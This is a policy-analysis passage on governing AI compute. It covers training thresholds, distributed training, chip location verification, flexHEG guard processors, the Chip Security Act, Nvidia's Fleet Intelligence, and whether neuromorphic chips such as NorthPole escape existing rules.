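After three years, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 20, so nobody can predict with much confidence how long a threshold will still cover models with a particular ability. Hardware is also getting cheaper. If efficiency triples every year and each dollar buys 30% more computation every year, as Epoch AI says it has in the past, the cost of matching a given model would fall about 59-fold in three years. A model that cost $100 million to train would then cost about $1.7 million to match.

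Lawmakers might respond by lowering the threshold each year, but Ball worries that it will become too low. The largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold that covers only the leading developers today will soon cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. A rule against a specific danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. The same threshold cannot also identify the most powerful developers for long, because that requires raising it as their models grow.

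Ball also argues that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which developers improve with a further round of training after the main one. DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1, supports this. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3, and the further training would have had to use twice as much computation as the original run to reach the EU threshold. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, which would cover everything a company builds, including systems it uses only internally. This seems the better approach to concentrated power. A regulator would still have to decide which companies to include, and computing capacity is a sensible criterion, alongside revenue.

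### Training in many places at once

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle. New methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges. In 2023, Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. This was a small demonstration of the method, taking 6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

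Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to spot from outside. The 2023 order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, applied only to machines in a single data centre. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed, and their servers draw around 128 megawatts, which would have made the site one of the largest in the world in 2023. If the owner spread them evenly over ten sites, each site would draw about 13 megawatts and none would reach the threshold.

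The owner would still need 100,000 chips. Sales records and cloud bills would show them wherever they were, and a threshold based on total training computation applies regardless of location. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for satellite monitoring but a smaller one for a register of owners. It would be a bigger problem for a register if many people pooled ordinary computers that the register didn't cover, but Sastry and colleagues expect that even decentralised training of a leading model would take enormous resources.

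### Computation after training

Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after it is trained. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would therefore match the computation of its whole training run after generating 45 trillion tokens.

Developers can also get better answers by using more computation for each question. A model might write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 1,000-token reply, or produce many answers and choose the best. The longer reasoning takes at least a hundred times as much computation as the short reply, but adds nothing to the training total. Sastry and colleagues note that many attempts by a small model can match fewer attempts by a larger one. A developer could stay below a threshold and make up some of the difference this way, but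 would need the extra computation for every answer.

Final training runs are also a small part of what a developer does with its chips. OpenAI split its computing capacity in 2025 about equally between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI. Epoch had earlier found that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A law that covers only final runs therefore leaves out most of the company's computing.

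A count of chips covers the inference capacity that an AI workforce would need, whatever the owner uses it for, but telling the uses apart is harder. Sastry and colleagues observe that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while one used for training usually reads data stored nearby. A company running a million copies of a model for its own purposes would have no customers to create that traffic, so from outside its chips might appear to be training. Chips that report their own use might help tell these uses apart.

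### Staying ahead with more compute

Sastry and colleagues accept these limits, but reply that actors with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too. If larger training runs keep producing better models, the strongest systems will still come from a few developers with very large data centres, and regulators can find those developers by their hardware. Large amounts of compute may even help developers discover better algorithms by letting them run more experiments.

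The reply is convincing as long as additional computation keeps producing better models and training does not become easy to spread across many sites. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both conditions. The reply also fits the coup scenarios that depend on being far ahead of everyone else, because a group could not easily overpower a government whose AI is a year ahead of its own.

But some dangers depend on what a system can do, regardless of who is ahead. A model that can help a president watch and prosecute his opponents will still be able to do so after a better one appears, and running it will take less hardware each year. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful, governable compute to build defences against what people can do with the rest. That could work against hackers or the makers of a virus, but it offers little protection against someone who controls the largest data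 centres or the government that regulates them.

The reply also assumes that a few developers will stay in front, which is part of what people worried about concentrated power want to prevent. Counting chips and computation can at least show whether the lead is growing. In a deliberately simple example, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A competition authority with access to cloud records could detect this shift years before it was complete, while the companies still depended on several rival suppliers for their chips.

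## Chips that report their location and use

Sales records and cloud bills show who bought or rented a chip, but not whether the buyer later shipped it to another country or what a company does with chips it owns and uses itself. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around a chip that reports, proves or limits how the chip is used. Such mechanisms could provide some of this missing information, but they could also give whoever operates them a great deal of power.

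### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 proposals by function. Monitoring shows what people are doing with computing capacity, verification lets someone prove a claim about it, and enforcement prevents or penalises a use. Ansari rated each proposal from published research and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A proposal rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no basic research, while one rated "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype.

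| Function | Mechanism | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records | Usable now | Providers already keep them, but they omit privately owned chips |
| Monitoring | Recognising AI work from its pattern of activity | Usable now if users cooperate, otherwise near-term | 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but no systematic tests against disguise |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Easy for one provider, but customers can split work among several |
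| Monitoring | Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power |
| Monitoring | Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Monitoring | Location tracking | Near-term in software, needs research in tamper-resistant hardware | Leading chips already have suitable security features |
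| Monitoring | Chip register | Near-term, though analysis of trade data is usable now | Few factories make advanced chips |
| Verification | Sealed processing areas that vouch for the work done in them | Needs research | Current versions do not cover many chips working together |
| Verification | Proof of training | Needs research | No method yet that is both efficient and provably secure |
| Verification | Records from a flexHEG (a guard processor beside the chip) | Needs research | Strong physical security could take several years |
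| Verification | Cryptographic licences for chips | Near-term with existing commercial features, needs research to resist governments | Existing features do not protect against an owner who attacks the chip physically |
| Verification | Training runs that need several parties' approval | Speculative | No prototype |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Usable now | No technical obstacle, but a lot of labour |
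| Enforcement | Refusing cloud access | Usable now | Providers already do it, but customers can go abroad |
| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | Near-term for whole clusters, speculative on the chip | Distributed training needs less and less bandwidth |
| Enforcement | Off-switches inside the chip | Needs research | New chips take years to design and to replace old ones |
| Enforcement | Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research, and politically speculative | Many countries would reject it |
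| Enforcement | Export controls | Usable now | Already in force, but dependent on few countries making the chips |
| Enforcement | Licences for large training runs | Usable now for reporting, needs research for enforcement by hardware | Laws already set reporting thresholds |
| Enforcement | Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Usable now, near-term for comprehensive controls | Export limits on the machines already exist |

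Nine of the 20 mechanisms have a form that regulators could use now, and none of these needs a new feature on the chip. They are mostly records and legal controls, and only one, physical inspection, is a way to verify a claim. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty between rival countries would need most are the least mature.

Counting operations on the chip is hard to secure against cheating. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's built-in software. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat. A more ambitious design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million,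 or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the blocks against attacks would make them larger.

Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, metering would be widespread some time between late 2031 and spring 2034. Adoption might go faster, because computing capacity is growing so quickly that meters on every new chip would soon cover most of the total. But Ansari warns that more countries may learn to make advanced chips in the meantime, which would leave no small group of governments able to require metering.

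In proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that the results match. This could show how a developer made a model, but not how many copies are running or whom they serve. Most of the mechanisms designed for AI chips also focus on training, even though the size of an AI workforce depends on inference.

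### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Location tracking is the most advanced of the mechanisms that rely on the chip itself. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and a demonstration of the method with H100s succeeded. The test has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
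2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

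Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most about 3,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within about 1,000 km.

| Round trip | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance through fibre |
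|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

A regulator who wants proof should use the larger distance, because part of the route could be a radio link, and radio travels through air at almost the speed of light.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, but an inspector suspects that it is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. If the chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Detours and busy networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Several servers can narrow down the location, since each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. The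 method works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about one millisecond to rule out China.

The test locates the device that holds the secret key. If someone copied the key, a different device could respond instead. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, which would then look the same as one that is broken or in storage. The test is much more useful with a register of the chips that should respond and inspectors who check on any chip that doesn't. With both in place, the chips that smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024 would have stood out when they stopped responding.

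Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Sending people to look for chips that don't report would probably cost more.

Even a perfect location test would not show who is using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use computing capacity abroad without importing any components. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, and every chip would pass the location test. American rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, but enforcing them depends on knowing who the customers are, so cloud records still matter.

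### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A House committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

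The later text is much more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, would require exporters to secure their chips with a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law's passage. A landmark-server test would qualify, as would regular on-site audits or a trustworthy American company's statement that it can account for all its chips. The requirement would cover chips for AI data centres abroad and exempt those in the United States. Commerce could waive the requirement if it unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied.

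Huizenga's text also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip that has left the country. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, "geofencing" that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but it does not clearly forbid them either. The department would also have to study further ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and could later require some of these measures.

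*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Senate's defence bill already included the act, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the act in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If it does so again in December 2026 and the June deadlines survive, Commerce will have until December 2027 to issue the final rule.

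### Nvidia's own tracking

An industry group that includes Nvidia has called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia introduced tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 without waiting for the law to require it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates a chip's position from network delays and other data. Customers install it themselves, and its code is open to inspection. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* notes that the software can report on chips but cannot disable them.

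The software was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites but has not disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid found no start date for the requirement.

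Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Even if each were worth five H100s, that would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The announcement still supports Ansari's judgement that software-based tracking was close to ready. It is weaker evidence that tracking stops smuggling, since nobody has published results and the company counting the chips also profits from selling them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips it sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China, but this did not reassure American senators. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

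### A guard processor beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would check how a chip is used as well as where it is. A second, "guarantee" processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor everything that goes in or out. It would apply rules that several parties had agreed on. Suppose a group of governments decides that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without an outside safety test:

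1. The governments sign the rule cryptographically, and the guarantee processor checks their signatures before loading it.
2. During training, the processor counts the operations and keeps a record that the developer cannot alter.
3. The developer shows the governments the signed record, which proves how much computation the training took without revealing the model or its data.
4. In a stricter version, the processor also halts the chip at the limit unless it has received approval to continue.
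5. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may disable the chip permanently.

A flexHEG could also help prove that no secret training run had taken place in a data centre. If the records account for all the computation there, none is left over for such a run. The proof would not cover unregistered chips elsewhere.

FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

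Rival governments would have to trust the same device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two guarantee processors, each designed and made by a different bloc of countries. The device would lock if their outputs did not match, so a hidden flaw in one could not change the result unless the other had it too. The duplication might raise the security features from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs, and putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible.

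Inspectors from both sides would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. The chance of catching at least one compromised device is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^(number of compromised devices)

The chance that random inspection finds at least one compromised device is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 1,000, and over 99% if there are 5,000. Random inspection would work well against a plot to train a large model in secret, which would need many compromised chips. It would be nearly useless against the theft of a finished model, because Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough for that.

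None of this requires unbreakable hardware. Ansari expects that a well-equipped government could break into individual chips, but not into thousands of them. The realistic standard, as in nuclear inspections, is that companies and criminals should lose more by cheating than they gain, and that governments should be unable to cheat without leaving evidence. Sabotage during design or manufacturing is a more serious threat because it could affect every chip in a production run.

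### What if the monitor is the danger?

Researchers propose monitoring chips partly to stop a small group from gaining unchecked power, but anyone who could watch or disable the world's AI chips would themselves have a great deal of it. This is the most serious objection to hardware-enabled mechanisms, and it applies even if they work perfectly.

Monitoring chips is the milder power, but it can still be misused. Officials could use the register in Huizenga's text to find smuggled chips, but also to learn which cloud companies serve a critic of the government or how quickly a competitor of a favoured firm is expanding. Private monitors could misuse information too. According to Jacobs, Fleet Intelligence records how heavily each chip is used and how chips exchange data, the same kinds of signal that researchers use to recognise AI training. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically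 receive every customer's location data. But Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, so if the company did collect all this information, it would know more about AI development than most governments.

Remote shutdown is far more dangerous. One proposal would give chips licences that expire, after which the chips would run at 1% of normal performance. If all Anthropic's chips had worked this way at the end of 2025, an official could have cut the company's capacity from the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s to 12,000 by declining to renew the licences. The American government's 2026 orders against Anthropic applied only to federal agencies and military contractors, but expiring licences would have given the government a way to stop Anthropic's work for everyone.

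These chips would also remove people who can refuse to carry out a shutdown. To shut down a data centre today, a government needs officials to prepare a legal order and agents to enter the building, and some of them may object or delay. If a chip's licence expires by default, the government only has to let it lapse. The company would then have to go to court while its chips stood almost idle. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, but the California court took six months to reach its final ruling for Anthropic, and few AI companies could survive a long wait. In Forethought's scenarios, a group gets exclusive access to the strongest AI by building better systems than everyone else, but a group that controlled remote shutdown could get it by turning off everyone else's systems.

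Other countries have a further reason to worry, because control would probably rest with the few states that make or design advanced chips, above all the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors. FlexHEG's designers concede that fully automatic enforcement is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

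Supporters of monitoring can fairly answer that leaving chips unmonitored does not spread power either. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the United States already decides which countries may buy advanced chips. But export controls lose much of their force once a chip has left the country. Remote shutdown would let the exporting country's government keep its power over the chip for as long as it runs.

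### Sharing the keys, opening the design or leaving out the switch

One response, from the flexHEG proposals, is to let a chip's licence depend on signatures from all or most of a group of governments, so that no single government could control it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the governments have to sign to keep the chips running or to stop them. The table shows the difference for a group of five.

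| Rule | How many can stop the chips | How many it takes to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| All five must renew the licence | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five must renew the licence | 3 | 3 |
| Three of five must order a shutdown | 3 | 3 |
| All five must order a shutdown | 5 | 1 |

If every government must approve each renewal, any of them can withhold approval to extract concessions from the others. If every government must approve a shutdown, one that breaks the rules can block it. A majority vote avoids both problems, but a deadlock would still stop the chips under a renewal rule and leave them running under a shutdown rule. A shutdown rule is therefore safer if the main worry is concentrated power, and a renewal rule is safer if the main worry is losing control of the AI itself.

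A related idea is to require several parties to approve each training run, which Ansari rates as speculative. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to choose the signatories or what to do when one fails to respond. The signatories are all governments, which might agree to let each other shut down domestic critics. A country could reduce that risk by giving one of its keys to a court or to the opposition in parliament, much as Forethought proposes dividing command over autonomous weapons.

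Open designs address a different fear, that the device contains a backdoor. The fear is reasonable, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Outside experts could inspect the plans for the guarantee processor, which could build on open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Aarne and Petrie accept that a subtle flaw might survive even in a published design, especially in the physical defences, which are harder to check than software. They suggest that rival countries justify every design choice to one another. Anyone relying on the device would still need to know that the factory had followed the plans. Even if it did, and the plans contain no backdoor, whoever holds the keys can still control the chip, so publishing the design does little to stop them from abusing that control openly.

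The simplest response is to let chips report without letting anyone turn them off remotely. Nvidia took this approach with Fleet Intelligence, and the Chip Security Act allows it. Smuggled chips would keep working, which is a serious drawback. A government that found some would have to persuade another country to seize them, or refuse to sell more chips to the people responsible. Those steps are slow because other people must cooperate, and they can ask for evidence or refuse. For anyone worried about concentrated power, that makes reporting the best of the three options at present. Reporting also relies on technology that is nearly ready, whereas the other two options are mainly ways to make much less mature hardware safer.

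Leaving out the switch does not determine who receives the reports or prevent someone from adding a switch later. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to tell congressional committees which security mechanisms it has chosen and why it wants to waive a requirement. It does not set up an outside check on how officials use the record of chips and their users. Congress could add one, for instance by letting an independent auditor see which entries officials had looked up and why.

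## Brain-inspired chips and the rules written for ordinary ones

A neuromorphic chip is a processor with a brain-inspired design. Most proposals for registers, location checks and usage reports are designed for graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. If a neuromorphic chip could run capable AI on far less power, or in a way that regulators could not measure, its owner might build up computing capacity unnoticed.

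The word "neuromorphic" has no settled definition. In the 1980s it meant circuits that used the physical properties of silicon to imitate nerve cells, but it now covers a wide range of brain-inspired hardware and software (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, *NeuroBench*, 2023). NeuroBench is a shared set of tests for comparing these systems with one another and with ordinary computers.

### Memory, spikes and learning

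A GPU keeps most of a language model's weights in memory separate from its processor. It fetches them for every token it generates, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Many neuromorphic chips reduce this delay by placing memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. IBM's NorthPole, a research prototype, has 256 cores, each with its own memory. The weights stay in the cores, and only small intermediate results travel between chips.

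Some neuromorphic chips also imitate the way nerve cells send signals. Their artificial neurons stay silent until they receive enough input, then send a brief pulse called a spike. Suppose a neuron fires when its running total reaches 1, and 10% of the total leaks away at each step. A single input of 0.4 leaks away without causing a spike. Three such inputs in a row bring the total to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, so the neuron fires and resets to zero. When little is happening, most neurons do no work, which suits a battery-powered sensor waiting for a sound or a movement.

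A few designs can learn while in use. Intel's Loihi, a spiking research chip now in its second version, can change the strength of the connections between its neurons as it runs. A device with such a chip could adapt to its owner's voice without contacting a data centre. A chip can have one of these features without the others, and which ones it has affects which rules might not cover it.

### Three tools that might fail

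*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic systems undermine three of the tools AI regulators rely on.

| Tool | What it assumes | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | More computation means more capability and risk | Spiking chips work only when something happens, so they need few conventional operations |
| Inspection of weights | The weights stay fixed, so an auditor can examine a copy | The chip changes its own weights during use |
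| Records of training data | Training ends before use begins, so the developer can list the data | The chip keeps learning from its surroundings |

The second and third arguments are strong when a device learns. Suppose a regulator approves a heart monitor that adapts to each patient, and a hospital gives it to 10,000 people. Six months later the monitors run 10,000 different models, none identical to the one the regulator examined, and nobody has a record of the heartbeats each one learned from.

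But this problem comes from learning during use, which ordinary hardware can do too. In one NeuroBench test, Yik and colleagues trained a conventional network and a spiking one to recognise 100 spoken words, then taught them 100 more from ten new languages, using five examples of each new word. On average, the conventional network recognised 80% of the added words and the spiking network 57%. A rule about devices that keep learning should therefore apply whatever chip they use.

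Many spiking systems do not learn on the chip. For *Learning and inference with correlated neural variability*, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then transferred the weights to Loihi. *Neurorobotic reinforcement learning for domains with parametrical uncertainty* describes the same approach for a robot that inserts parts. In both cases an auditor could examine the weights before the transfer. *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2021) showed that training on a spiking chip is possible, but its small demonstration is very far from training a leading language model.

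### Seventy-three times the tokens per watt

Kashif and colleagues support their argument about compute thresholds with results from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024). Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters at 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, while one H100 ran the same model at 406 tokens per second on 700 watts.

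- NorthPole: 28,356 ÷ 672 = 42.2 tokens per second for each watt
- H100: 406 ÷ 700 = 0.58 tokens per second for each watt

NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per watt as the H100. The arithmetic is right, but the H100 was answering one request at a time, while the NorthPole system was answering 28 at a time.

This matters because a GPU that handles many requests together can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. When the H100 handled one request at a time, it did about 2.4 trillion operations per second to generate tokens, well under 1% of the 990 trillion it can do, because it spent nearly all its time waiting for data. The effect can be even larger on other tasks. In *Neuromorphic computing for content-based image retrieval*, an older Nvidia GPU took 1.3 milliseconds per image when processing one at a time, but less than a hundredth of a millisecond per image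 when processing 4,096 together.

Appuswamy and colleagues also tested GPUs with more requests, and the gap shrank a great deal.

| Chip | Requests at once | Tokens per second per card | Watts per card | Time per token | NorthPole's advantage in tokens per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1,772 | 42 | 1 ms | |
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 700 | 2.5 ms | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 700 | 4.8 ms | 8.8 times |
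| A100 | 64 | 3,190 | 400 | 20 ms | 5.3 times |
| L40S | 64 | 3,002 | 350 | 21 ms | 4.9 times |
| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 72 | 46 ms | 2.2 times |

IBM's researchers openly presented the factor of 73 as the comparison at the fastest response any of the GPUs achieved. Speed is valuable for some uses, but the L4, a low-power GPU, still gave each user more than 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The figures between 2 and 9 are more relevant than 73 for estimating how large an AI workforce a given power supply could support.

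The comparison also favoured NorthPole in two other ways. All the chips stored the weights as 4-bit numbers, but NorthPole also used mostly 4-bit numbers for its intermediate results, while the GPUs used 16-bit ones because the researchers knew of no suitable 4-bit software. Appuswamy and colleagues consider this a secondary cause and attribute most of NorthPole's advantage to fast on-chip memory. They also couldn't measure how each GPU's power draw varied with the number of requests, so they used the same figure throughout. An H100 that is mostly waiting for data probably draws less than 700 watts. But NorthPole was made with an older manufacturing process than any of the GPUs, so a modern version might do better.

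### What kind of chip NorthPole is

Each core of the NorthPole chip multiplies blocks of numbers at a fixed rate, up to 4,096 operations per clock cycle with 4-bit numbers, much as the matrix units in a GPU do. The chip does not use spikes, and it resembles the brain mainly in where it keeps its memory. Kashif and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat it as an event-driven chip whose work has no direct equivalent in conventional operations.

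Its operations are therefore easy to count. At two operations per parameter, the 3-billion-parameter model needs:

2 × 3 billion = 6 billion operations per token

NorthPole and the H100 both need 6 billion operations for the same model, though NorthPole uses less energy to do them. Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole needs about a hundredth as many operations as the H100, which would be surprising, since both chips multiply by the same weights.

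NorthPole also cannot train the models it runs. It is an inference chip, and its weights stay fixed once the host computer has loaded them. Kashif and colleagues cite the IBM paper for the claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, but nothing in that paper supports the claim. IBM trained the 3-billion-parameter model beforehand on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a five-hundredth of the EU threshold. The model is exempt because it is small, and it would also be exempt if it ran on an H100.

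A newer system still depends on GPUs. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, put 288 NorthPole cards in a rack and ran a model with 8 billion parameters. They spent two weeks training the model further on eight H100 GPUs to adapt it to NorthPole's less precise numbers without losing accuracy.

### Escaping the threshold or escaping the definition

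A chip can fall outside the legal definition of an AI chip without helping anyone avoid a training threshold. NorthPole is a good example. The rack performs 60,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 208 trillion per card. Under the formula in the American export rules, each card has a rating of:

208 × 8 ≈ 1,670

This is far below the main limit of 4,800 and about a tenth of an H100's rating. The rules also cover some slower chips that are fast for their size, but NorthPole is large, so it would probably not be covered there either. The formula can measure NorthPole, but the chip falls outside the rules because it is slow.

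Monitoring the supply chain would leave a more serious gap. NorthPole keeps the whole model on the chip, so it doesn't use the fast memory that a regulator might count. GlobalFoundries makes it on a process several generations old, so counting TSMC's most advanced chips would miss it too.

This gap also affects hardware that isn't brain-inspired. Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues describe a cloud service, run by the chip company Groq, that also keeps models in on-chip memory and serves hundreds of billions of tokens a day. Nvidia now offers a Groq-based inference system to work alongside its general-purpose chips. A register that covered only chips suitable for training would miss a growing part of the hardware that runs AI, so anyone relying on it could underestimate the size of an AI workforce.

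Keeping a model on the chip takes many chips, which makes secrecy harder. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers. At 4 bits each, its weights take up about 60 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of one H100. A NorthPole data centre would also not be hard to find by its power use. The rack draws about 30 kilowatts, so its export rating is 16,000 per kilowatt, compared with 12,400 for a server with eight H100s. A NorthPole site would therefore draw only about a quarter less power than an H100 site with the same total rating.

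Some methods do escape a training threshold, but they work on ordinary hardware. One is to have a model reason at length when it is used, and Ansari describes two others. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller one. The developer could keep the teacher private and sell only the smaller model, which might stay below the threshold.

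Spiking chips are harder to compare with GPUs, but regulators can still count what digital ones do. When a neuron fires, its spike goes to every neuron it connects to, and each of those adds a number to its total:

operations = spikes × connections reached by each spike

A hundred spikes that each reach 50 neurons cause 5,000 additions. Yik and colleagues counted operations this way and found that a spiking network needed fewer than a conventional one on one task but more on another. To predict a monkey's finger movements from its brain activity, the spiking network needed 276 additions per prediction, while an equally accurate conventional network needed 3,836 multiplications, each followed by an addition. To recognise spoken words, the spiking network needed about 73 million additions per one-second recording, against about 8 million multiply-and-add steps for the conventional network,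 and it was less accurate. These counts leave out the work of updating each neuron, such as calculating the leak.

The wording of a law could still create a loophole. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, and a developer who trained a network with whole numbers or spikes might argue that the training used very few. This loophole is easy to close, since the American order of 2023 and California's law count integer operations too.

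| Case | Does it escape a training threshold? | Does it escape a definition based on chip speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Large model trained on GPUs and run on NorthPole | No | The GPUs do not, but the NorthPole cards do |
| Small model distilled from a large one on GPUs | Often | No |
| Long reasoning on GPUs | Yes, because it happens after training | No |
| Digital spiking network trained on the chip | No, if the law counts integer operations | Probably, while the chips are small |
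| Device that keeps learning after sale | Partly, if the law stops counting at sale | Depends on the chip |
| Analogue chip used for training | Unclear, since there is no agreed way to count | Unclear |

Small devices matter for safety and privacy, but they are much less likely to help anyone seize a state, because that would take a large number of capable systems, which still require a lot of hardware. Neuromorphic chips would become a serious problem for monitoring if they could train leading models, but none of the NorthPole or Loihi systems described here comes close to doing so.

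### Energy per inference

Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy each chip uses to produce one output on a standard test:

energy per inference = power × time ÷ number of outputs

*Real-Time Edge Neuromorphic Tasting From Chemical Microsensor Arrays* compares chips on one task, identifying a drink from sensor readings. A GPU drew 9.6 watts for 3 milliseconds, using 29 millijoules. Loihi took almost twice as long but drew only 0.015 watts, so it used about 0.1 millijoules.

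The measure works for any kind of chip, but the result depends heavily on the task and on what the figure includes. Kashif and colleagues put Loihi 2's energy use at 0.0025 millijoules for recognising a handwritten digit. On the robot task in *Neurorobotic reinforcement learning for domains with parametrical uncertainty*, the same type of chip used 0.053 millijoules, about 20 times as much. The Loihi figures for the drink and robot tasks exclude the chip's idle power. Yik and colleagues want energy to be a main measure for neuromorphic systems but acknowledge that it is notoriously hard to measure precisely.

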